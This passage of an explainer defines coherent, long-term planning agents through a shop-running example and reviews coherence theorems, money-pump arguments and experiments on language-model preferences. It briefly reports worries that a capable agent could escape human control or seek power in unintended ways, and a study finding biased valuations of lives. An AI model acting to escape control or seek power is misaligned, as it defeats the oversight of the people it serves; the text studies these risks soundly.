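# Coherent, long-term planning agents: what the term means and what such agents could do

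## What is meant by a coherent, long-term planning agent

A coherent, long-term planning agent is a system that keeps the same goal over time, plans long sequences of actions to achieve it, and carries them out. The term comes up in discussions of advanced artificial intelligence, where many arguments about the loss of human control assume that such systems will exist.

A sceptical reader may reasonably ask what "coherent, long-term planning agent" means, what such an agent would plan to do, and how it would get knowledge that only other people have, a difficulty that the economist Friedrich Hayek described in 1945. The answers about plans and knowledge depend on the meaning, because the phrase combines several properties that often occur separately, and an agent with some of them may behave quite differently from an agent with all of them.

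An example helps keep the properties distinct. Suppose someone gives an AI agent a small shop, some money in a bank account, and a year to make the shop profitable. The agent can order stock, set prices, write to suppliers and customers, and pay bills, but nobody tells it how to do the job.

### Agents, goals, plans and policies

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the usual textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. The shop agent's sensors are its inbox, sales records and bank balance, and its actuators are the messages it sends and the payments it makes. A thermostat is also an agent under this definition, with a thermometer as its sensor and a switch as its actuator.

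Many researchers find this definition too broad. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the word's use in AI to a 1973 paper and finds that it has had no settled meaning since. Bent would require an agent, at minimum, to have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep a picture of its surroundings from one interaction to the next. Basic chatbots don't meet these requirements. Bent also wants an agent's goals to adapt to the environment, which fits poorly with most safety arguments, where the agent changes its plans but keeps the same goal. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats agency as a matter of degree, with systems becoming more agentic as their goals and environments grow more complex and as they plan, adapt and act more on their own. An AI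 that ran a whole company would rank higher on that scale than a personal assistant. An advantage of the broad textbook definition is that it leaves the narrower requirements to the words "coherent", "long-term" and "planning".

A goal is a way of ranking outcomes. For the shop, more money at the end of the year ranks above less. A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent chooses in advance because of the outcome it should lead to, usually with branches (if this supplier refuses, try the next). A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, often written a = π(h), where h is everything the agent has observed so far and a is what it does next. Every agent has a policy, but only some choose their actions by making plans. The thermostat's policy is to turn the heat on below 19 degrees and off above 21. A shopkeeper with thirty years' experience may reorder milk well by following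 a similarly simple rule.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system is planning or following good learned habits. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a goal-directed system as one that consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Because this describes behaviour, a well-trained policy could satisfy it in familiar conditions without planning. The difference is most likely to show in unfamiliar situations.

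An agent can also think carefully about its next step without planning. Suppose that in May a wholesaler offers the shop a thousand umbrellas at half price. Taken alone, it is a good purchase, but it would use up the cash for June's rent. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) lists three minimal requirements for coherent planning over many steps. The agent has to evaluate the future explicitly, so that it considers June at all. It has to factor the value of later outcomes into its present choice, so that the unpaid rent counts against buying in May. And it has to limit its commitments, perhaps by buying only fifty umbrellas, so that it can still change course.

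### Two definitions from writing on AI safety

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in the journal *Science*, wrote about what they called long-term planning agents. The five authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI. When Michael Cohen appeared on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy in October 2024, the host read him the definition: an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects A to be "more conducive to a given goal over a long time horizon". One way to write the preference is

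E[G | A] > E[G | B]

where G is how far the agent achieves its goal by some distant date and E is the agent's own expectation.

An agent that forecasts poorly still fits the definition, though it plans badly, because the definition refers to the agent's own expectations. The definition also doesn't require the agent to carry out its plans. A program that drafted five-year plans for the shop and handed them to a human owner would qualify if it preferred the plans it expected to work.

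The policy proposal also considers competence. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen was a fellow, gives the central demand that governments should not permit developers to build "sufficiently capable" agents of this kind. The reason is that testing whether a very capable agent would escape human control requires giving it a real chance to do so, and it might succeed. Cohen told the podcast that the main example in current research is a reinforcement learning agent with a long horizon, meaning a system that learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over a long period. He also said that some long-term planning agents would in theory be "not only benign but magnificent", so the definition alone doesn't establish that an agent is dangerous.

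Not all later writers use the term in its original sense. Osogami uses it for agents that plan over extended periods "far more effectively than humans", which makes a level of ability part of the definition. Cohen and his co-authors treated ability separately. Two people who agree on every fact about present systems could therefore disagree about whether long-term planning agents already exist.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith comes closer to describing what the full phrase means in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, though his question there is what must be true of an AI before it would seek power in ways its makers did not intend. His answer covers both the incentives such an AI would face and the sort of agent it would have to be. Five of the conditions on the agent together describe a coherent, long-term planner.

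The agent must be capable of agentic planning, which means it can search over plans, choose among them by some criteria, and execute the one it chooses. In the shop, it might compare stocking cold drinks for the summer with adding hot food, and then place the orders. A second condition is that this planning must drive the agent's behaviour. Carlsmith gives the example of a language model that writes a decent business plan on request. The model did not choose its words by predicting their effects and preferring those effects to others. The shop agent must place an order because its comparison favoured that order, not just because shops tend to place orders like it.

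The agent also needs execution coherence, which means that it later carries out the plan it chooses now, without dropping it or undermining it for the sake of something else. People often fail at this, and Carlsmith gives the example of resolving to go to the gym every day. A shop agent fails at it if it decides in March to stop giving discounts but in April gives them again to anyone who asks.

The two remaining conditions concern the agent's goals. Carlsmith's "consequentialism" means only that some part of the agent's motivation is directed at outcomes in the world. The shop agent meets this condition if it aims to have money in the account, but not if it aims only to produce cheerful monthly reports. The agent's time horizon must also be long enough for a plan to produce results. Somebody with ten minutes to finish a coding task gains little from an elaborate scheme to acquire more computers.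 Carlsmith generally has in mind agents that pursue real-world objectives over more than about a month, so a year running the shop is easily long enough.

The definition is otherwise fairly easy to meet. Carlsmith thinks existing AI agents already satisfy the conditions on planning, execution and outcomes, at least in weak forms, but he finds the time horizon harder to judge. He also does not assume that the agent has a consistent utility function, a single numerical scale on which it ranks every outcome. Much of the older theory uses "coherence" to mean that kind of consistency, so an agent could be coherent in Carlsmith's sense but not in the older one.

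### What "coherent" can mean

Most uses of the term share the idea that many small consistencies add up to a larger property. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* illustrates this with a stored table of Fibonacci numbers. If the first two entries are 1 and each later entry is the sum of the two before it, the whole table is correct. For an agent, the small checks compare one choice with another, and the larger property is that the choices together serve a goal.

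Preference coherence is the kind of coherence that economists and decision theorists have studied most. An agent has it when its choices are consistent, so that no series of trades leaves it worse off by its own standards. A shop agent lacks it if it would pay to switch from supplier A to supplier B, pay again to switch from B to C, and pay once more to go back to A.

Having consistent rankings is different from execution coherence. An agent with perfectly consistent rankings could still lose track of its plan in August because its notes from February are no longer in its memory. Conversely, an agent could carry out every plan it made but base those plans on inconsistent rankings.

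Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, work with another sense again, which concerns mistakes. They run one model on the same question many times, usually at least thirty, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that stays the same from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Error incoherence is variance divided by total error, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the right price for an item in the shop is $5. An agent that sets $7 in every run has a squared error of 4, all of it bias, so its error incoherence is 0. An agent that sets $3 in half its runs and $7 in the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but its average price is right, so the error is all variance and its error incoherence is 1.

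The measure needs an external target, here the $5, so it gives little information about how well the agent serves its own goals. An agent that pursued the wrong goal with complete consistency would score 0, yet this is the kind of agent that worries writers on loss of control. The score can also rise while the agent improves, if its steady mistakes disappear faster than its erratic ones. In the models that Hägele and colleagues tested, all from 2025, errors grew more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or acted. This is some reason to doubt that a system that is steady over ten steps will stay steady over a thousand, though it doesn't directly measure whether such a system keeps to a plan.

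### What "long-term" can mean

An agent's concern horizon is how far into the future it cares about consequences. The exact date matters. In the shop example, an agent that cares about nothing after 31 December has a reason to sell the shelves on the 30th. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI systems with unlimited horizons, but he thinks some work, such as helping a company grow over five years, calls for fairly long ones.

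The prediction horizon is how far ahead the agent can forecast better than a simple rule of thumb. For the shop, the rule might be that sales in each coming week will match this week's. If the agent forecasts better than that rule for only three weeks ahead, its prediction horizon for sales is three weeks, whatever deadline its owner has set. It can still prepare for later months, such as by keeping cash in reserve, but it can't choose between two plans by predicting their detailed results in November.

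Textbooks can blur the difference between how far ahead an agent can foresee and how far ahead it cares about. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines the planning horizon as how far ahead in time an agent plans, and uses a dog as its example. The dog comes when its owner calls, to get a reward moments later. It probably does nothing for the sake of a goal months away, whereas people work now to get a holiday next year. The example doesn't show whether the dog lacks the concern or the foresight. The difference matters for a machine because a designer can set the two separately. In the podcast interview, Cohen described his design for an agent that works inside a sealed room. Its episode, the only period whose reward counts, ends before the door opens. If the agent were intelligent enough, it would understand how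 its actions affected the whole world outside, but none of those effects would count in its choices.

Foresight also needs information. The shop's November sales may depend on roadworks the council has discussed, or on a family two streets away planning to open a rival shop. Both definitions rely on the agent's expectations but don't specify where they come from, which is where Hayek's difficulty applies.

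The task horizon measures what present AI systems can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks in its collection, METR pays skilled people to do the work and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. An agent with a two-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. The two hours are the person's time, not how long the agent can run alone. On tasks it completes, an agent is typically several times faster than a person. One of the measure's main developers, writing for METR (2026), describes the horizon as an amount of "serial human labor", work in which one step has to follow another.

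The word "serial" matters for the shop because much of a year's trading consists of separate short tasks. By METR's rule, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. Tuesday's milk order likewise has little to do with Monday's complaint, and an agent with a short task horizon could get through many such days. But the money, the contracts and the shop's reputation connect one part of the year to another, as do decisions that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Nobody can say in advance how large that connected part is. A full-time working year is about 2,000 hours, and METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, which are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success.

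### Some familiar systems

Running for a long time does not by itself make a system a long-term planner. A thermostat may keep the same target for thirty years, but it makes no plans or forecasts. A chess engine does plan many moves ahead, and it ranks positions very consistently on a single scale, but its goal does not extend beyond the game and its plans cover only pieces and squares. A basic chatbot can write a sensible five-year strategy for a shop, but it does nothing to carry the strategy out, because its task ends when the reply is complete.

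Companies are hard to classify as coherent or incoherent. A company pursues aims for longer than most of its employees stay, and it finishes projects that none of them could finish alone, but its sales and finance departments may pursue conflicting goals for years. Hägele and colleagues report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence, roughly how well a single goal accounts for what an entity does. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. These rankings are impressions, and this is a loose sense of coherence. Still, companies do run shops at a profit for a year, so a system can evidently complete long projects despite a fair amount of internal disagreement.

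## Consistent preferences and the money-pump arguments

An old argument about how advanced AI will behave relies on preference coherence alone. An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money through trades that each look good to it. According to this argument, a capable agent will therefore have consistent preferences, and any agent with consistent preferences acts as if it were maximising expected utility. If every step held, people would know something important about the shop agent before anyone built it.

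### Expected utility and the four axioms

Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the idea with a bet that pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads and costs £4 if it lands tails. The average payoff is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3, so the bet looks worth taking.

Money is often a poor measure of what an outcome is worth, though. Suppose the shop has $4,000 in the bank, which has to cover June's rent, and somebody offers the agent the same bet in dollars at a thousand times the size. The average gain is now $3,000, but tails would close the shop. Say the agent values closure at 0, carrying on as before at 60, and carrying on with an extra $10,000 at 100. The expected utility of the bet is then

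0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

and the agent does better to refuse and keep its 60. The general formula is

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(a, s)

where s runs over the ways the world might be, Cr(s) is how strongly the agent believes in each, and U(a, s) is the value to the agent of what action a would lead to there.

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers like the 60 exist for any agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions, or axioms. The preferences are between prospects, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each.

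Completeness requires that, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. Continuity requires that if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it prefers a gamble between X and Z to the certainty of Y when X is likely enough, and prefers Y when Z is likely enough. Independence requires that if the agent prefers X to Y, then it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of X to a 30 per cent chance of Y when the other 70 per cent leads to the same outcome in both cases.

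An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if it is possible to assign a number to every outcome so that the agent always prefers the prospect with the higher expected number. The 60 means that the agent is indifferent between carrying on as before and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of the extra $10,000 and a 40 per cent chance of closure. The 0 and the 100 are arbitrary, like the numbers a thermometer uses for the freezing and boiling points of water. The theorem covers every agent that chooses as if it did this arithmetic, whether or not it actually does.

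### A money pump, with prices

The theorem does not cover gains or losses from trade. Money-pump arguments are meant to link inconsistent preferences to such losses. Suppose the shop agent with circular preferences among suppliers A, B and C has a contract with A and $100 to spare, and will pay a $10 fee for each switch.

| Trade | Contract afterwards | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | $100 |
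| A for B | B | $90 |
| B for C | C | $80 |
| C for A | A | $70 |

Every trade gives the agent something it prefers, even after the fee, and yet it ends with the contract it started with and $30 less. Two more rounds would leave it with $10. The pump works at any fee small enough for the agent to accept all three trades. (Preferences that reverse with time can cause a similar loss.)

Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the risks of advanced AI, used this kind of reasoning to predict how advanced systems would behave. Bales sets out a simple version with two premises. First, an agent that violates any of the four axioms will accept some series of trades that guarantees a loss. Second, developers will work hard to make advanced systems competent, so these systems won't be vulnerable to predictable losses, which are a form of incompetence. It follows that advanced systems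 will satisfy the axioms and behave as expected-utility maximisers. For this conclusion to be useful, Bales adds a third premise, that knowing a system maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do. Each of the three premises has met serious objections.

### Thornley and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputed the first premise in 2023. Writers on AI safety had for years cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk following a dominated strategy (one that is worse than some available alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in none). Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none of them proves this.

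The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects axioms to utilities and has no bearing on losses without a further argument. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. They show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept a set of bets that loses whatever happens. The complete class theorem also deals with dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. That leaves the money-pump arguments, which rest on assumptions about how an agent responds to offers.

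Thornley concentrated on completeness, which rules out what he calls preferential gaps. An agent with no preference between two things may have such a gap, or it may be indifferent. You can tell which by slightly improving one option. Somebody who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer whichever pot gains an eleventh. Somebody choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none if the egg comes with a dollar.

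In the shop example, let A be the lease on a corner site near the station, A+ the same lease with $500 off the first month's rent, and B the lease on a site beside a school, with quite different customers. The agent prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. Suppose it holds A+. Someone offers B in exchange, and the agent has no objection, so it accepts. Someone then offers A for B, and it accepts again for the same reason. It now holds A when it could have kept A+ by doing nothing, so it has lost $500 by its own standards.

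Unlike in the supplier pump, the agent here has no reason to accept every trade, since turning down B or A would not go against any of its preferences. Thornley therefore proposes that the agent never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. Once it has given up A+ for B, it can't accept A, so it stays beside the school and loses nothing by its own standards. Thornley argues that an agent can follow this rule without acting against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades will come up, and it can reason backwards from its later choices to its earlier ones.

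The rule has drawbacks. The agent must remember what it has turned down, which is a long list after a year of trading. Its choices also depend on its history. If one agent gave up A+ to get the school lease and another held the school lease from the beginning, the first must refuse A and the second may accept it, so no utility function defined over leases alone describes both agents. Knowing about trades in advance is a demanding requirement too. If the school lease unexpectedly fell through and only A remained, the agent would have to break its rule or have no premises. Thornley answers that the loss in such cases comes from the agent's ignorance and doesn't show that its preferences are defective.

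Yudkowsky replied that he would swap incomparable goods in whichever direction completed the money pump, since an agent with no preference between them wouldn't object. This assumes that the agent accepts any trade it doesn't mind, but an agent following the rule refuses some of these trades. A better observation from the same debate is that such an agent behaves roughly as if it had picked a utility function at random and kept to it. After enough choices, it could look much like a maximiser, even though its preferences were incomplete at the start.

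John Wentworth and David Lorell gave a more ambitious reply in "Why Not Subagents?" (2023). They treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can veto any trade. Suppose one member of the shop's committee cares about profit and the other about customers' goodwill. A loyalty discount would add 10 points of goodwill and remove 2 points of profit, and a delivery charge would do the reverse. One member vetoes each proposal, so the committee gains nothing. If the members agreed beforehand to let both proposals through, each would gain 8 points. Even if only one proposal will ever come up, and each is equally likely, both members benefit from the agreement because each expects to gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4 points. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the members have a reason to make such agreements until the committee acts as a single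 maximiser, for instance one that gives profit and goodwill equal weight.

This pressure is real, but the bargain has to be binding. Otherwise, once the delivery charge is in place, the member who cares about profit would prefer to veto the discount. The reasoning also works best where both sides can gain. Accepting both proposals yields more profit and more goodwill than refusing both, so an agent that compares whole plans could accept both and still have no preference between the station and the school. Sami Petersen argued in response to Wentworth that incomplete preferences need not make an agent vulnerable.

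Wentworth later accepted a claim close to Thornley's. He wrote that the classic theorems assume properties that powerful agents do not obviously have, and that proving a theorem about powerful agents would first require a sound mathematical definition of a powerful agent. He also knew of no theorem about agents that are only approximately coherent, the kind people are likely to build.

Continuity causes a separate problem for the first premise. Bales describes an agent so averse to some outcome that it will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of it, another to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk, and so on without end. That may be foolish, but the agent gets something for each penny, so its loss isn't guaranteed and there is no true money pump. Bales is less persuaded by Thornley's point, and suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed when the aim is to model how an advanced system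 behaves.

### Whether consistency predicts anything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that maximising expected utility would not by itself make advanced agents goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) explains that whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks that exact history above every other. For example, a creature that lies twitching on the ground maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to those twitches and 0 to everything else.

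The same device lets us describe the agent in the supplier pump as consistent. In a similar case from Bales, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. These trades don't prove that its preferences are circular. It may value a banana most at the first swap, a carrot most at the second and an apple most at the third, in which case it got what it wanted every time.

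A long-term planner can't use this excuse so freely. If the shop agent cares about the money in the account on 31 December, it gains nothing from having been with supplier B in January, so the $30 is a loss. Wentworth argues more generally that consistency requirements have real content when an agent values distant outcomes, but very little when it values its own immediate actions. The prediction then depends on an added assumption about what the agent wants. Bales similarly argues that people must already know something about a system's utility function to learn anything from the claim that it maximises expected utility, and he thinks that knowledge might be more useful than the theory.

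Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, gave two answers to Shah. The first is that consistency may make some behaviour much more likely even if it rules none out, so logical possibility is the wrong test. The second is that consistency concerns what happens inside an agent as well as what it does. She compares two parked cars. The couple in one is happy to sit there, while in the other, one partner wants to drive to the mountains, the other wants to drive to the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple has a reason to settle their dispute, and when they do, the car will probably move. An agent with conflicting preferences may likewise have a reason to revise them, even if an observer could interpret everything it has done so far as consistent.

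Grace expects such revisions to leave an agent much as it was, but with less internal conflict. Suppose it sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes refuses to give more than that, with a range of indifference up to fifteen. It will probably settle on a rate such as twelve, and is very unlikely to come to prefer one precise sequence of trades. Since it would no longer work against itself, it would also pursue its aims more forcefully, so she thinks pressure towards consistency is probably also pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Shah responded that the claim she was answering was not the one he had meant.

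Grace does not claim that the pressure is strong. AI Impacts lists several conditions for an agent to change itself for this reason. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, and the likely loss must be large enough to be worth its attention. It must want to become consistent rather than conclude that the losing trades were good ones. It must also be able to change its own preferences, unless its makers do so for it. After hundreds of thousands of years, humans still make inconsistent choices in well-known puzzles about risk.

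Bales goes further and rejects the second premise, that advanced systems will avoid every such loss. He points to company boards, which face fierce competition and often decide by majority vote. Suppose that on a three-person board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director may have a consistent ranking, but the board's preferences are circular. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because the risk is small or the method has other advantages.

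A weakness in an AI system's preferences does no harm until somebody finds it, can exploit it and wants to. Perfectly consistent preferences would not protect the system against fraud, threats or better-informed traders. Removing every inconsistency also takes effort that developers could spend on making the system better at, say, finance. And exactly maximising expected utility is computationally intractable once an agent represents the world in enough detail. Bales therefore expects competition and development to push advanced systems only towards a closer approximation of expected-utility maximisation, mostly in situations that they often meet and that carry a serious risk of exploitation.

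That seems about right for the shop. Someone would soon notice an agent that cycled through the same three suppliers every week, and its owner would fix or replace it. But an inconsistency in its preferences between two leases that come up once in ten years could last indefinitely. We therefore have to measure how consistent an actual system is.

### Testing language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made the best-known attempt. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them by answering only "A" or "B". They put each pair in both orders, pooled the answers and fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

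P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns a difference in utility into a probability. A difference of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent, and a difference equal to the square root in the denominator gives about 84 per cent. The better the formula predicts the model's answers, the closer the model comes to having a single scale of value.

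In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes formed a preference cycle, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a model chose between each pair by tossing a coin. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a named museum, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the fitted values were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

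One criticism is that the format of the questions creates some of the preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that countries received fairly even scores on a five-point scale with a neutral option, but formed a clear hierarchy on a four-point scale without one, much as they had in the forced choices.

Forced choice is a particular problem when testing completeness, because a model with a preferential gap still has to answer "A" or "B". Researchers have used the word "completeness" for several different measurements. Mazeika and colleagues take a model's growing decisiveness as a proxy for it. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) counts how often a model picks the same option when the order changes. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measure how reliably a model answers with one of the options on the menu. Thornley's test would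 add a small bonus to one option and check whether that decided the model's choice. None of these measurements does that, so a model could score well on all of them and still have many preferential gaps.

The evidence on transitivity is better, though it depends on the subject. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments, each with a stated average return and level of risk. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, and every model was averse to risk. The strength of a preference was less stable, and could change when an option moved within the menu or when the researchers added a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the others. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, so these shifts could change a choice only when the model was nearly indifferent. Buchanan and Foster also trained one open model to match chosen levels of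 risk tolerance, and it matched them with high precision. An owner might therefore be able to change an agent's default attitude to risk.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences between moral violations, which are harder to compare than options described by two numbers. Five models read pairs of short scenes in which someone violates a moral principle, such as loyalty or fairness, and chose which violation was worse. Each model compared seven principles at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, giving twelve sets of choices per model and sixty in all. In 36 of the sixty sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more likely choice on every pair. In only 8 did the model follow that ranking with at least 90 per cent probability on every pair.

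A single ranking fitted 36 of the 60 sets, which is far above chance. Seven items make 21 pairs, and if a model leaned at random on each pair, a single ranking would fit only about one set in 400. The models' choices clearly had some order, but it was fragile. When Wasson and colleagues reversed the presentation of the same pairs, the ranking, or the pattern of violations, changed in 26 of 30 cases. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest of the five models, with a ranking that fitted ten of its twelve sets. All five models answered with their reasoning modes off, and models that reason first may do better or worse.

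Wasson and colleagues also found that pooling the answers can create an order that none of the separate sets contains. When they averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. Suppose, for example, that in one set a model picks A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with 0.9, and C over A with 0.6, which is a cycle. In another set it picks B over A with 0.6, C over B with 0.6, and A over C with 0.9, which is a cycle in the other direction. On average it picks A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.65 each, so it seems to rank A first, B second and C third. *Utility Engineering* also pooled answers, over both orders of presentation. The finding is a reason to check the separate sets before fitting a single scale to all of them, though it doesn't show that pooling produced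 the low rate of cycles in that paper.

A model's task can change its preferences too. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the utility measurements with 50 outcomes and five models, both with no task and while each model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall rankings were similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another varied more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

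In principle, a trader could use this to run a money pump, selling something to an agent in the context where it values the thing highly and buying it back in the context where it doesn't. More capable models were not less sensitive to context. Of the five models Trhlik and colleagues tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, and the smallest, with 8 billion parameters, was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits poorly with the idea that preferences simply become more coherent as models improve.

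Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models can't avoid some inconsistency. A language model picks the words most likely to follow a text, or samples from the likely ones, and choosing the most likely description of an action is structurally different from choosing the action with the highest expected value. Goldstein derives circular preferences and a money pump from certain assumptions, including that the model's probabilities respect the meaning of sentences. The low rates of cycles in some experiments don't refute this, because a system's violations of transitivity can be very rare.

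The argument applies mainly when someone puts each question to the model in a fresh conversation. Within one conversation, the model can see its earlier choices and stay consistent with them, so Goldstein allows that a coherent agent may exist for as long as the conversation lasts. A shop agent that ran for a year, though, would have to carry its preferences through many conversations. Goldstein also sees a possible benefit in inconsistent preferences, since people might use money pumps to strip a dangerous system of its resources.

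Even a stable ranking need not influence what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work was judged best. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Language-model judges compared the two pieces without seeing the promise.

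The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since their work won 76.8 per cent when they were directly asked to try hard. The promises did have some effect, because the work got worse when the sponsor's cause was harmful. These findings are compatible with the 60 per cent result in *Utility Engineering*, because models answering the museum question were making another choice, whereas Zhou and Ackerman asked for effort towards an outcome. Their tasks were single pieces of writing, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would pursue a preferred outcome through a longer plan.

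## How an agent plans many steps ahead, and how far ahead prediction works

An agent can rank outcomes consistently without knowing how to reach the ones it ranks highest. To plan, it also has to predict what its actions will lead to and find a good sequence of actions among a very large number of possible ones. Prediction and search both get harder as the plan gets longer, for different reasons.

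### The planning loop

Suppose that in late April the shop agent is considering whether to sell cold drinks over the summer. It starts with a model of the world, which is anything that predicts what will follow from a given action in a given situation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a model only has to reproduce the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. The shop agent's model must link warm weather to drink sales, but it can leave out the colour of the shelves.

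The agent then lists some candidate actions. It could buy a fridge for $600, which would be worth nothing by the autumn, hire one for $150 a month, or do without. Next it predicts the results of each action. Suppose its model gives a 60 per cent chance of a warm summer and a 40 per cent chance of a cool one. Over the four months of summer, drinks would earn $400 a month if it is warm and $100 a month if it is cool. The agent will be able to tell from the first month's sales which kind of summer it is. It values each result, in this example by the money it adds to the account.

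| Plan | Warm summer | Cool summer | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a fridge | +$1,000 | −$200 | $520 |
| Hire one for all four months | +$1,000 | −$200 | $520 |
| Hire one, and return it after a month if the summer is cool | +$1,000 | −$50 | $580 |
| Do without | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent chooses to hire the fridge and return it if May is cool. That plan is worth $60 more than buying because it has a 40 per cent chance of saving $150.

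After acting, the agent compares the result with its prediction. A heatwave might bring in $900 in May, or the fridge might break down. After a surprise, the agent corrects its model and plans again from the new situation. Engineers often build controllers that plan many steps, take only the first, and then plan again. Without replanning, a long plan tends to go wrong even when the model is good. If each of 12 predictions has an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all 12 are right is only 54 per cent.

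### Counting later rewards for less

The table counts a dollar in August the same as a dollar in May. Reinforcement learning agents usually count later rewards for less. Such an agent tries to maximise the discounted sum

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward loses value by that factor for each step the agent has to wait.

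If every reward is 1, the discounted sum is 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 that is 100, so the agent values an endless stream of equal rewards as much as 100 of them received immediately. Researchers call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon. Rewards beyond this horizon still count. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the first 100 steps account for only about 63 per cent of the total weight. By step 500 the weight is below 0.01.

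The effect on the shop depends on the length of a step. If a step is a day, in early January the agent values $1,000 on 31 December at about $26. If a step is an hour, the agent's effective horizon is about four days. To get an effective horizon of a year with daily steps, the designer has to set γ at about 0.9973.

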